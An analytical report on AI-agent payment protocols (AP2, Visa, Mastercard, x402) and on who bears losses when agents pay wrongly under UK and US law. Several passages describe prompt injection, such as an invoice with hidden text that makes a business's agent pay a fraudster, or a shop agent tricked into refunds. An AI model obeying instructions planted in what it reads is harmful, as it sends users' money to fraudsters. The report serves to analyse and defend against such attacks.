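AP2 also lets the agent provider sign the mandate for the user. The provider runs the trusted surface, and the merchant trusts the provider to have obtained the user's consent. This is simpler because users don't need their own digital credentials. But in a dispute, the signature proves only that the provider recorded the user's consent. British banks in the cash machine cases also relied on records from their own systems, and their customers had no good way to challenge those records.

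Preventing duplicate purchases also depends on the provider. The agent must not sign a second order under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 suggests, but does not require, that ordinary code check each order before it is signed with the agent's key. Wallets, networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

Some details of AP2 look unfinished. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. Another uses 20000 to mean $200. A company that read 20000 as dollars would allow a purchase a hundred times too large. Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards for proving identity online. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added payments made while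 the user is absent.

### Visa checks the agent, Mastercard records the instructions

AP2 is meant to work even if nobody trusts the agent, and it leaves screening agents to other systems, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Many automated programs visit a shop's website, and the shop needs to tell a customer's shopping agent from a program that copies its prices or tests stolen cards. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that Visa vets each agent for trust and reliability before giving it a signing key. The agent then uses the key to sign its requests to the shop.

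Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to check the signature on an agent's request with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the agent understood its user. An approved agent that has read a prompt injection still has the same key, so its signature is still valid.

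Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop, is closer to AP2. It produces a chain of three signed records. The card provider's record identifies the cardholder and the key on her device. The cardholder's record contains the agent's limits and identifies the agent's key, and the agent's record contains the final purchase. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the first record lasts about a year, the second between 24 hours and 30 days if the cardholder leaves the decision to the agent, and the third about five minutes.

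Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two schemes as complementary. AP2 sets out how the parties communicate the user's consent, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a bank or merchant can check for itself. Mastercard and Google are giving their schemes to the Alliance.

Verifiable Intent enforces limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. It also records a product's name, brand, colour and size, but does not enforce them. Mastercard gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop. If the agent bought a child's racket from that shop for $40, it would be within the limits on amount and merchant, and the wrong size would not stop the payment. The record may help the user prove later that she wanted an adult's racket.

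In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), presents the scheme as a way to settle disputes "quickly and fairly". The draft specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and so does AP2. Good records make it easier to establish what happened, but the parties still need a rule for who bears the loss.

### Chat checkouts and payments between machines

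The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, is for purchases inside an AI assistant. The natural safeguard for this kind of checkout is a token that works at only one merchant and up to a set amount. A thief who stole the token could not use it at another merchant, but the token offers no protection against theft by the merchant it was issued for.

OpenAI withdrew its instant checkout pilot, according to Clifford Chance. Visa later announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring payments into ChatGPT. TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* lists the partnership's safeguards as tokens, spending controls, restrictions on merchants and the user's consent before each transaction.

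The x402 protocol, from Coinbase and Cloudflare, is mainly for software that buys from other software. An agent might request a single weather forecast or one answer from another company's AI model. The seller's computer replies with 402, the web code for "payment required", and the agent pays automatically. These payments often use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

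An x402 payment shows that the agent's wallet paid what the seller requested. By itself, it is poor evidence that a person wanted to buy anything. AP2's sample code combines the two protocols so that an x402 payment can carry a mandate.

| Scheme | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The recorded limits, and that the order was within them | That the seller is honest or the purchase sensible |
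| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That an approved agent sent the request | That the agent understood its user |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Which cardholder set the limits and which agent used them | That the product was the one she had in mind |
| Token for one merchant | That only this merchant can use it | That this merchant will deliver |
| x402 without a mandate | That a wallet paid the amount requested | That a person authorised the purchase |

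All of them protect the payer better against strangers and agents that don't follow instructions than against a dishonest payee. If a payer is tricked into booking a holiday flat that doesn't exist, signing a mandate with a fingerprint protects them no better than approving the payment with a fingerprint in a banking app.

Sellers face a similar problem when they use their own agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes a British retailer that considered giving AI agents access to its payment, pricing and stock systems. A security review found that prompt injections could trigger unauthorised discounts or fraudulent refunds. The account comes from ControlCase, which wants to sell such reviews, but the danger is plausible because a shop's agent also has to read whatever customers send it.

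### Adoption by the middle of 2026

People made few payments through agents in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) described adoption as "relatively limited" in April. Clifford Chance heard at the June event that x402 had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but that volumes had since fallen considerably. Some of the early traffic may have come from incentives rather than real demand. The number of transactions is also a poor guide to the amount of money involved, since x402 was built for very small payments.

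In Britain, the Payments Association, a trade body, surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers. It found that 58% believed agents had already bought something from them; 27% were definite, and 31% suspected it but could not confirm it. With 100 respondents, even a random sample could be off by ten percentage points.

According to the same report, neither the card networks' agent schemes nor web protocols such as x402 had produced meaningful volumes at British merchants. Both findings could be true, because an agent can use a customer's saved card on an ordinary website without identifying itself. Retailers also have no standard way to recognise agents, so some may have mistaken other automated traffic for them. If agents are using ordinary checkouts, their purchases lack the new safeguards and nobody can count them reliably.

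Banks were still testing agent payments. Visa reported that its Agentic Ready programme, in which banks test payments started by agents, was live with more than 20 partners in the UK and Europe, and that over 85 more would follow in Asia Pacific and Latin America. The British participants include Barclays, HSBC UK, Nationwide and Revolut. In March, Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

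Customers are cautious too. The payment company Worldpay found in 2025 that 31% of British shoppers would let an agent shop for them and 68% wanted full control over what it bought. Mastercard reports that only one person in ten is willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. These figures come from different questions, and many respondents may have taken "shopping" to mean only searching.

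McKinsey estimates that agents could influence $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer retail revenue worldwide by 2030. "Influence" could include every purchase for which somebody asked an assistant for advice, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much money agents will spend.

### Who pays for a disputed purchase

Card networks' own rules, not laws about AI agents, currently mostly determine who bears the loss when an agent's card payment goes wrong, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Those rules already divide fraud losses between shops and card issuers, but they were not written for disputes in which the buyer gave an agent permission to spend and the agent spent the money badly.

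*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. TinyFish says that Visa's public rulebook makes the consumer responsible for the agent's actions, and that the company supplying the payment token and the instructions has no role in authorising or settling the payment. Evidora (2026) seems to contradict this, saying that Visa has confirmed its zero-liability promise for payments by AI agents, so cardholders do not pay for unauthorised charges. TinyFish and Evidora are both vendors writing on their own blogs.

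The two accounts are consistent if liability depends on whether the agent had authority. If a thief takes over the agent, its payments are unauthorised and the cardholder gets her money back. If the agent makes a poor choice within its instructions, the payment is authorised and she bears the loss unless the merchant did something wrong. Cases between these two are harder to settle. For example, a prompt injection can make an agent buy something its user never wanted, at a permitted shop and below her spending limit.

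TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the example of an agent that has permission to spend up to $500 at travel merchants and books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the purchase is within the limit and the merchant does its job. Visa requires companies to keep the order confirmation and the cardholder's payment instructions for 120 days. To settle the dispute, somebody would also need to know what the cardholder asked for, in her own words, and why the agent chose that flight.

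The Payments Association asked British retailers who should pay when an agent told only to research options completes a £2,000 purchase, and the retailers disagreed.

| Who should pay | Share of retailers |
|---|---|
| Depends on circumstances and contracts | 24% |
| Several parties together | 21% |
| AI vendor or model provider | 18% |
| Payment firm | 15% |
| Consumer | 13% |
| Merchant | 9% |

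The merchants surveyed chose merchants least often. Large retailers were more likely than the others to name the AI vendor (29% compared with 12%), although those subgroups are small. Under AP2, this purchase should never go through, so it is an easier case than the wrong flight.

### American Express's promise

American Express has gone further than the other networks by announcing, in April 2026, that it would cover some mistakes by agents. The company's *The next generation of commerce* promises this cover for "the future", with full terms to follow. The cover would apply to credit cards that American Express itself issues in the United States. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it the purchase instructions that the cardholder approved.

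If the purchase departs from those instructions, American Express will refund the full amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. The cardholder must first try to return the purchase, if possible. The company may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time.

Suppose a customer asks for a direct flight to Denver for under $500, and the agent books a connecting flight for $450. If the airline refuses to take the ticket back, she seems to have a good claim. If she had asked for the best flight under $500, she might get nothing. Under the published wording, the reason for the error doesn't appear to matter, so a purchase caused by a prompt injection could qualify if it broke her instructions.

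It is sensible for American Express to bear the loss, because it issues the card, runs the network and decides which agents to register, so it can turn away an agent that makes too many mistakes. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's terms, it may well be the cheapest cost avoider. The exclusion for vague instructions also gives customers a reason to be precise, much like the rule Shavell favoured, under which the seller pays unless the customer was careless.

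The published terms do not mention any payment from the agent provider. If American Express bears the whole cost, the provider's main reason to reduce errors is the fear of losing its registration, which is a much less precise incentive than paying for each mistake.

The other difficulty is that the written instructions American Express receives may be only a sentence or two long, even if the customer spent several minutes telling the agent what she wanted. A vague summary makes a refund less likely, so it could protect American Express from a claim even if nobody intends it, just as a poor warning could protect a bank under Britain's voluntary code. American Express has a strong commercial reason to treat its customers well, but a smaller card issuer that copied the terms might not.

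### How much fraud the remaining checks catch

In the earlier model, d is the fraction of frauds that a check catches. AP2's designers in effect assume that the agent's own d is unreliable when somebody is trying to mislead it. This is a cautious design assumption, not a measurement. The true rate will depend on the AI model and the attack, and will change as both improve. Even a high average would offer limited reassurance, because an attacker can try many versions of a message and keep the one that works.

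A spending limit catches every fraud above the limit and none below it. Suppose 60% of fraudulent offers for the running shoes exceed the woman's £100 limit. At first d, the share of fraudulent offers caught, is 60%. Once criminals learn what limits people usually set, they will ask for £95, and d will fall towards zero as fraud is displaced within a single type of payment.

The mandate is still useful because it reduces L, the amount at risk, even if nobody recognises the fraud. If her card would otherwise have allowed £3,000, the mandate cuts the most she can lose by 97%, to £100.

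However, small losses can add up when many people use the same agent, because a web page that misleads one copy of an AI model will probably mislead other copies. If the page misleads 10,000 agents into paying £95 each, the total loss is £950,000, but no single victim has lost enough to justify much of an investigation. A limit on each mandate does not cap the total. The agent provider or the card network might notice 10,000 similar payments to a new shop, but only if it monitors for them, and that depends partly on whether it is liable for the losses.

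Tighter mandates stop more bad payments. For example, a list of allowed shops would block every payment to a fake shop that is not on it. But the user has to spend time writing the list, and she misses bargains at shops she left off. The work of writing the list is a form of verification friction that comes before the purchase instead of at the checkout. Clifford Chance reports a concern that people won't understand their mandates and will accept pre-set instructions, which could make agents much less useful.

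### Asking the user to approve

If the agent instead asked her to approve every purchase, she would probably stop reading the requests carefully. If it sent 20 requests a month and one in 1,000 was fraudulent, she would see a fraudulent one about once every four years.

Suppose she reads one request in four and recognises half of the frauds she reads about. Then d is 12.5%. If each request takes ten seconds and her time is worth £15 an hour, it costs about 4p. A request prevents an average loss of 0.6p on a £50 purchase and 12.5p on a £1,000 purchase, so it is worth making only for the larger purchase. The break-even point is about £330. These figures are invented, but requests should generally be most useful when they are rare and concern large payments, partly because people are more likely to read rare requests.

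People's stated preferences roughly match this. Worldpay found that shoppers were most willing to delegate routine purchases under $100 and few would delegate anything above $1,000.

The best evidence on whether people would read approval requests from agents comes from payments people made themselves. Akesson and colleagues found that redesigned payment screens worked better than warnings, so the layout of AP2's trusted surface may matter more than its wording. An approval request for an agent's purchase could be harder to judge than an ordinary payment, because the user has not seen the shop or the alternatives, but the user also has no fraudster on the phone urging them to approve it.

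Agents also change the cost of checking. For any check that an agent can complete alone, the cost of customers' time, h, is close to zero, because an extra two seconds of verification doesn't annoy an agent. A check that needs the user may cost more than it did before, because she is no longer there to respond immediately. If concert tickets sell out in ten minutes and she responds an hour later, she misses the tickets.

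AP2 lets the merchant bring the user back to confirm an order, and a card issuer or wallet can also require an extra check. Fourez expects merchants to judge when an autonomous purchase needs confirmation. But the merchant loses the sale if the user doesn't answer, and it has little reason to ask if a valid mandate is enough to win a dispute.

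## Who bears the loss when an AI agent pays the wrong party

Card networks' rules settle many disputes about what an AI agent bought. Small businesses often pay their suppliers by bank transfer instead, and the British refund rules for transfers assume that a person approved the payment. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, by Arzu Abbasova, describes a loss that fits these rules badly. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, published the paper on 2 December 2026.

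In Abbasova's example, a very small business uses an AI agent to pay everyday bills under £1,000 each. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner did not click on a malicious link or approve the payment.

The invoice example is hypothetical, but fraudsters have already reached people through AI systems. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters set up copies of the site. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found that some of these copies were appearing in ChatGPT's answers to shoppers. A shopper who pays one of the fake shops has at least looked at it and believed it was real, whereas the fraudster in the invoice example never had to convince a person.

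### What each party stands to lose

Suppose a business's AI agent pays a £900 invoice to the wrong party. If the payment was unauthorised, the business's bank must refund it. If it was an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the sending and receiving payment firms split the refund under the reimbursement requirement. If it was neither, the business has no right to a refund under either rule.

| Legal result | Business bears | Sending firm bears | Receiving firm bears |
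|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | £0 | £900 | £0 |
| APP scam, with the full £100 excess | £100 | £400 | £400 |
| Neither | £900 | £0 | £0 |

The sending firm does best if neither the scam rule nor the unauthorised-payment rule applies. If one must apply, it prefers the scam rule, because the receiving firm then pays half. The receiving firm prefers the unauthorised-payment rule. The agent provider pays nothing in any of the three rows, unless its contract with the business makes it pay or it is itself a payment firm.

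Both rules protect microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A larger company has no claim under the reimbursement requirement, and its contract with the bank may also remove some of its protection against unauthorised payments.

### Whether the payment was unauthorised

Under regulation 67 of the 2017 Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, using the form and procedure agreed with the payment firm. An owner can therefore authorise next month's invoices today without approving each one.

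The bank would argue that the owner authorised the payment. She gave the agent authority to pay invoices below £1,000, and it paid one for £900. The instruction reached the bank in the agreed form, and the bank could not see the invoice, let alone the hidden text. If a false invoice had fooled a human bookkeeper, nobody would deny that the business had authorised the payment.

The owner would reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers, and the fraudster isn't one of them. As Abbasova points out, permission to pay an invoice does not necessarily include permission to follow malicious instructions inside it. A thief with a stolen password also sends instructions in the agreed form, and his payments are unauthorised, so the form alone doesn't establish that the owner authorised the payment.

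An owner's refund claim depends a lot on what she told the agent. Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose who receives the money. If the owner's instruction was "pay the suppliers on this list, using the account numbers on file", a payment to a new account number is outside it. If it was "pay any invoice below £1,000 that looks right", her claim is much weaker. Many owners will probably accept whatever wording the agent provider offers, without realising that it could decide a refund claim.

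The bank bears the burden of proof, which helps the customer somewhat, but the agent provider is likely to hold the best evidence. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), providers will need to reconstruct the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and why the agent did or did not ask for confirmation. A provider may be reluctant to hand over a log showing that its agent followed a fraudster's instructions.

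The Philipp case discussed a bank's duty to make inquiries when a customer's human agent appears to be defrauding the customer. The owner could also try to extend this duty to an AI agent under a fraudster's influence. However, the AI agent is not stealing for itself, and a £900 payment to a new account would rarely look suspicious enough to trigger the duty, though it might if the supplier's name didn't match the name on the account.

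### Whether it was a scam on the business

The reimbursement requirement applies when a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to someone the consumer did not intend to pay. The definition of "consumer" includes microenterprises and charities, so the business qualifies. But the requirement may not cover this payment, because the fraudster deceived the business's software.

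The bank argues that the owner had no false belief about the invoice, because she didn't know it existed, and that nobody persuaded her to do anything.

The owner can answer that a company or charity has no mind, so a fraudster can deceive it only through whoever acts for it. If the fraudster fools the bookkeeper, the rule surely covers the business even though its owner saw nothing. When software replaces the bookkeeper, the same business loses the money and the fraudster gets it in the same way. The word "manipulate" also fits software better than "deceive" or "persuade".

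Under criminal law, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a machine that responds without human involvement (Fraud Act 2006). But according to Abbasova, the refund rules do not make clear what happens when the target of a fraud is software.

The bank's two arguments are in tension. It answers the first claim by treating the agent's decision as the owner's, and the second by treating the agent as separate from her, so that a fraud on the agent isn't a fraud on her. If she makes both claims, she faces the same tension in reverse. Neither side's position is strictly contradictory, because one rule is about consent and the other is about deception, and a person can consent to a series of payments without believing anything false about any of them. But the Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable, and it may be reluctant to let a bank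 win both arguments.

If the bank wins both, the business bears the whole £900. Neither payment firm then has a direct financial reason to check similar payments more carefully, although only the receiving firm, which holds the fraudster's account, can see who opened it.

### How the result changes with the facts

If the hidden text also raised the amount to £1,400, above the owner's limit, she would have a much stronger claim that the payment was unauthorised. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the core issue with agent payments is when a payment exceeds the payer's authority, either because the AI made something up or because it pursued its goal too far. He expects the answer to depend on the rules about consent, the payer's duty to follow the firm's terms, and liability for unauthorised payments.

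Where the limit is stored also matters. A bank that held the £1,000 limit in its own systems should have refused the payment and has little defence. If only the agent provider knew about the limit, the bank could say that the owner, by connecting the agent to her account, led it to believe that the agent could pay any amount. However, authorisation under regulation 67 depends on whether the payer consented, regardless of what the bank knew, so the bank might have to refund a payment it could not have recognised as unauthorised. That gives banks a reason to insist on holding customers' limits themselves.

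If the agent misreads a genuine invoice, the owner's position is worse. The agent might pay £960 on an invoice for £690 or, in one of Ashfords' examples, pay twice after misreading an update. There is no fraudster, so the reimbursement requirement cannot apply. The payment was probably authorised, because the owner gave the agent the job of reading invoices. An honest supplier will return the extra money, and English law generally lets a payer recover money paid by mistake. If the agent got a digit of the account number wrong, the bank executed the payment correctly under the 2017 Regulations, though it must make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

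The business bears any remaining loss unless it has a claim against the agent provider. Ashfords warns that users would find agents hard to trust if they bore the loss from every payment that was technically within the agent's permissions, but that useful agents might become uneconomic if providers had to pay for every unexpected result.

The owner might instead have given the agent her online banking password and access to the one-time codes on her phone. Addleshaw Goddard notes that customers are responsible for keeping their security credentials safe. Even if the payment was unauthorised, the bank could refuse a refund on the grounds that she was grossly negligent in sharing her credentials. She could reply that using a well-known company's product as its instructions suggest is not comparable to writing a PIN on a card. The outcome would probably depend on how the company described its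 product and how clearly the bank had warned her.

This arrangement also defeats strong customer authentication, which is meant to confirm that the account holder is present. Here the password and code confirm only the presence of her agent. Because the agent looks like an ordinary customer, the bank can't apply any extra checks it has designed for agents.

A safer arrangement uses a payment initiation provider, a regulated company that instructs payments from a customer's account at another firm. If such a payment is unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the payment initiation provider if that company was responsible. An agent provider with this status could therefore have to pay for some of its agent's mistakes. But Addleshaw Goddard explains that a system that initiates payments or holds funds may need authorisation, while one that only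 stores card details or passes them to merchants may not. This gives a provider that wants to avoid the liability a reason to only store or pass on card details.

The scam reimbursement requirement covers only Faster Payments and CHAPS, so it does not apply to card payments. If the card payment was authorised, the payer has to rely on the card network's dispute rules or on section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Section 75 makes a credit card issuer jointly liable when a seller breaks a contract or misrepresents what it sells, for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Someone whose agent bought £150 shoes from a copy of the Russell & Bromley site might be able to claim under section 75, but a limited company cannot.

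In its response to the FCA's review of AI, the consumer group Which? warned that a bank could reject such a claim by arguing that a third-party shopping agent breaks the chain between borrower, lender and seller. Banks can already make that argument about some PayPal payments. The argument seems stronger if the agent provider takes the customer's money and pays the shop itself, and weaker if the agent enters the customer's card number on the shop's website.

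### UK official positions, March to July 2026

UK authorities agree the rules may need to change, but none has said who should bear the loss in a case like Abbasova's. In its payments priorities report of 25 March 2026, the FCA promised to consider whether agent payments need new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. On 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said regulation would be key to how agent payments evolve, according to MLex's *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI* (2026).

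The most detailed official discussion appeared on 6 July, when the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance that it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors (Mills, 2026). Mills found that the payments rules were written on the assumption that a human approves the payment. Britain has no standard way for a consumer to delegate authority to an agent across financial services, and no register of the companies that operate agents. When an agent sends a payment instruction, the firm that receives it has no official way to tell the agent from an impersonator. Mills proposed that the FCA build the foundations for agents in finance, including rules on liability, but left the decision to its board.

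Mills also predicted that if a payment firm cannot tell who will bear a loss caused by someone else's agent, it will probably ask the customer to confirm each step rather than rely on her advance permission. These confirmations would create so much friction for customers that the agent could no longer act alone.

This is a prediction based on incentives, and the review does not measure how many firms behave this way. An example with invented figures suggests the prediction is plausible even if the confirmations are useless. Suppose a bank expects the Ombudsman to treat 40% of cases like the £900 invoice as unauthorised payments, 30% as APP scams and 30% as neither. Its average cost per fraud is 40% of £900 plus 30% of £400, or £480. If the bank instead makes the owner approve every payment, she may approve the fraudulent one because the invoice looks normal. She has then clearly authorised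 the payment and the fraudster has clearly deceived her, so the case counts as an APP scam and the bank pays £400 instead of £480.

The approval screen saves the bank £80 but stops no fraud. The owner's average loss also falls, from £300 to £100, although she now has to approve every invoice. The receiving firm takes on the losses they avoid, and its average cost rises from £120 to £400. Unclear liability can therefore lead to checks whose main purpose is to change the payment's legal category, much as some banks used warnings under the voluntary code.

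According to Mills's consumer research, about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise they would lack the usual formal routes to compensation. Customers who don't know about a gap in their protection won't choose a provider that fills it, as Shavell's argument about uninformed customers implies.

In *Growth and regulation* (Bailey, 2026), a speech at the Mansion House on 14 July, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey explained that a principal is typically responsible for an agent who stays within the authority given, while an agent who exceeds it becomes responsible. That depends on the agent being a person or company that can bear responsibility. Bailey asked whether the principal is responsible at all times if an AI agent cannot be. He suggested that the agent might be better described as a tool, with its user "fully liable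 for all that is done and not done".

In the invoice case, treating the agent as a tool would weaken the owner's first claim, that the payment was unauthorised, because the software's payment would be her own. It would strengthen her second claim, because a fraudster who manipulates her tool is more plausibly manipulating her. Bailey did not discuss the refund rules and said that these were not questions for the Bank of England to answer. He warned, however, that full liability might lead users to constrain their agents in ways that go against the direction of AI innovation. Some constraints, such as a list of verified account numbers, are welcome because they help prevent fraud.

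### The Treasury consultation

On the same day, the Treasury opened the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which ran until 6 October. In it, the government acknowledges that the 2017 Regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents. In Question 15, it asks how payment regulation needs to adapt, and whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The question does not mention refunds for APP scams, the other half of Abbasova's problem. Respondents could still raise them, but a reform limited to the listed rules could clarify consent without settling whether a fraudster can "deceive" a business through its software.

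The government wants Britain to lead the world in agent payments. It says they can "remove payment friction" for consumers, save them money and better match their preferences. It also plans to replace the detailed law on strong customer authentication with broader FCA rules, after an earlier review found that the technical standards had reduced fraud but created burdensome friction.

Some of that friction is waste, such as retyping a delivery address, and an agent can remove it without harming anyone. But the consultation does not distinguish it from useful friction, such as the pause in which an owner notices that a supplier's bank details have changed. Ashfords argues that some friction protects people, and gives transaction limits, confirmation thresholds and an immediate stop button as examples.

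One proposal elsewhere in the consultation could help with limits that the bank never sees. The government intends to give payment initiation providers a new right relating to variable recurring payments, which let a company take varying amounts from an account within agreed limits. Under this right, a bank might have to let the provider lodge a mandate for a series of payments. If the mandate included the payee's account number, the bank could reject a payment to a fraudster's account without needing to understand the invoice.

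The government said it would give further details of the reforms after the consultation. In December, two months after the consultation closed, Abbasova still described agent payments as a regulatory grey area.

### The FCA's plans in October and November

In October, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and the execution of its transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The plan follows *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, the regulator's chief data, information and intelligence officer. The four topics largely match the foundations Mills had recommended.

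The FCA gave more practical guidance in late November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. On 30 November, the FCA also called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

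The guidance asks each firm to weigh liabilities that the law has not yet settled. A cautious bank could refuse every payment it knows comes from an agent. Some customers would then give their agents a password, and the bank could not single out those payments for different checks. A bank that accepts agents openly can at least ask what limits apply to them.

A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for regulatory compliance even if another company supplied the AI. This applies to a bank that uses an agent, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when the agent belongs to the customer. The FCA warned technology providers that calling themselves technology companies does not exempt them from authorisation. Whether an agent provider needs authorisation for payment services depends on what its agent does.

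### Customers who hand over access in the United States

In American law, who bears the loss depends more on whether the customer handed over access to her account than on what she agreed to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, summarises the limits on a customer's losses. She bears no more than $50 if she reports the problem within two days of discovering it, and no more than $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that there is no cap. As in Britain, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

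Regulation E makes an exception when a customer gives someone an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. For example, a woman who lends her cousin her debit card and PIN to withdraw $50 generally has no claim if he withdraws $500. The exception does not apply if someone obtained the device through fraud or robbery.

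The Consumer Bankers Association says customers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make", but it treats the question as unsettled. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the company behind an agent counts as a person but the agent's software does not. A bank could argue that the customer gave her login details to that company. She could reply that she gave them to a tool, and that no other person started the transfer.

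The exception for fraud may not help a customer when a fraudster uses prompt injection, because he never obtains her login details and only influences the software that already has them. If a criminal instead tricked her into signing up for a fake agent service, he would have obtained the details through fraud, and she should keep her protection.

Britain and the United States could reach different results when an agent breaks a clear limit. Suppose a consumer allows an agent to spend up to 1,000 in the local currency and it pays 1,400. In Britain, she has a good argument that she never consented to the payment. In the United States, she might bear the whole loss because she gave the agent access, even if everyone agrees that it exceeded her instructions. Her best protection there would be to notify the bank quickly, but that would prevent only later losses. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan,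 warned in October about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer", according to Abbasova.

Abbasova's small business would be even worse off, because the 1978 Act protects only consumers' accounts. An American business would have to rely mainly on state commercial law and its contract with the bank.

Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether letting an agent shop gives it that authority. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his account. He could not claim that the spending was unauthorised, even if a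 different person had done it, because he had benefited from the arrangement.

The card networks' voluntary promises often protect American customers better than the law does. Merchants help pay for that protection through card fees, so an agent looking for the lowest price may choose a cheaper payment method that lacks it, such as a stablecoin. The customer sees the saving immediately but may not learn that the protection is missing until after a loss.

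A customer who bears the loss could sue the agent provider, but participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in late 2025 doubted that many would. Legal costs can exceed a small loss, and providers' terms often require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. These obstacles weaken the provider's incentive to prevent small errors, even if the law would hold it responsible.

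The Consumer Bankers Association's January paper concluded that new federal rules were unlikely and might be unnecessary, and suggested private network rules instead. The association's members lose little from delay if the access exception covers agents. But the association later argued in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that AI needs the kind of clarity the 1978 Act gave electronic payments. It reasoned that the Act had helped those payments grow because customers trusted them more and banks knew what they would have to pay for.

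## Who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes

Suppose a small shop asks its AI agent to buy 100 desk lamps at £20 each, and the agent orders 1,000 from a wholesaler. The wholesaler delivers them with a bill for £20,000, due in 30 days. The shop hasn't paid yet, so no bank has had a chance to question the order. If the shop pays, the refund rules for payments won't help, because the shop is paying a genuine supplier for goods it received. Whether the shop loses money depends on whether the order binds it.

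A payment firm stands between payer and payee and may refund the loss. But most contracts have only two parties, and one may profit from the other's mistake, as the wholesaler does here by earning a margin on 900 lamps the buyer didn't want.

### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company with the power to make contracts for somebody else, called the principal. Actual authority is the permission the principal has given the agent. Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led the other side to believe. If a shop introduces Maria to a wholesaler as its buyer but privately tells her to spend no more than £5,000, a £20,000 order exceeds her actual authority. The wholesaler can still hold the shop to the order, because the introduction gave the wholesaler good reason to think she could place it. If Maria had neither kind of authority, the shop would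 owe nothing, but the wholesaler could generally sue her for claiming a power she lacked.

Nobody can sue an AI agent. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". On that view, an order placed by a shop's software is the shop's own act, so the shop can't escape the contract by arguing that the software exceeded its authority.

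The idea of authority still helps show what the other side could reasonably believe. If the wholesaler had received a signed mandate with a limit of 100 lamps, it could hardly claim it thought the shop wanted 1,000.

### The American act of 1999

American law has long allowed software to form contracts. The Uniform Law Commission wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999 as a model for state legislatures, and nearly every state has adopted it. Under the Act, the "electronic agents" of two parties can make a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent is a program that works without a person reviewing each step. The official commentary describes it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The commentary also discusses future programs that would act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the law to them.

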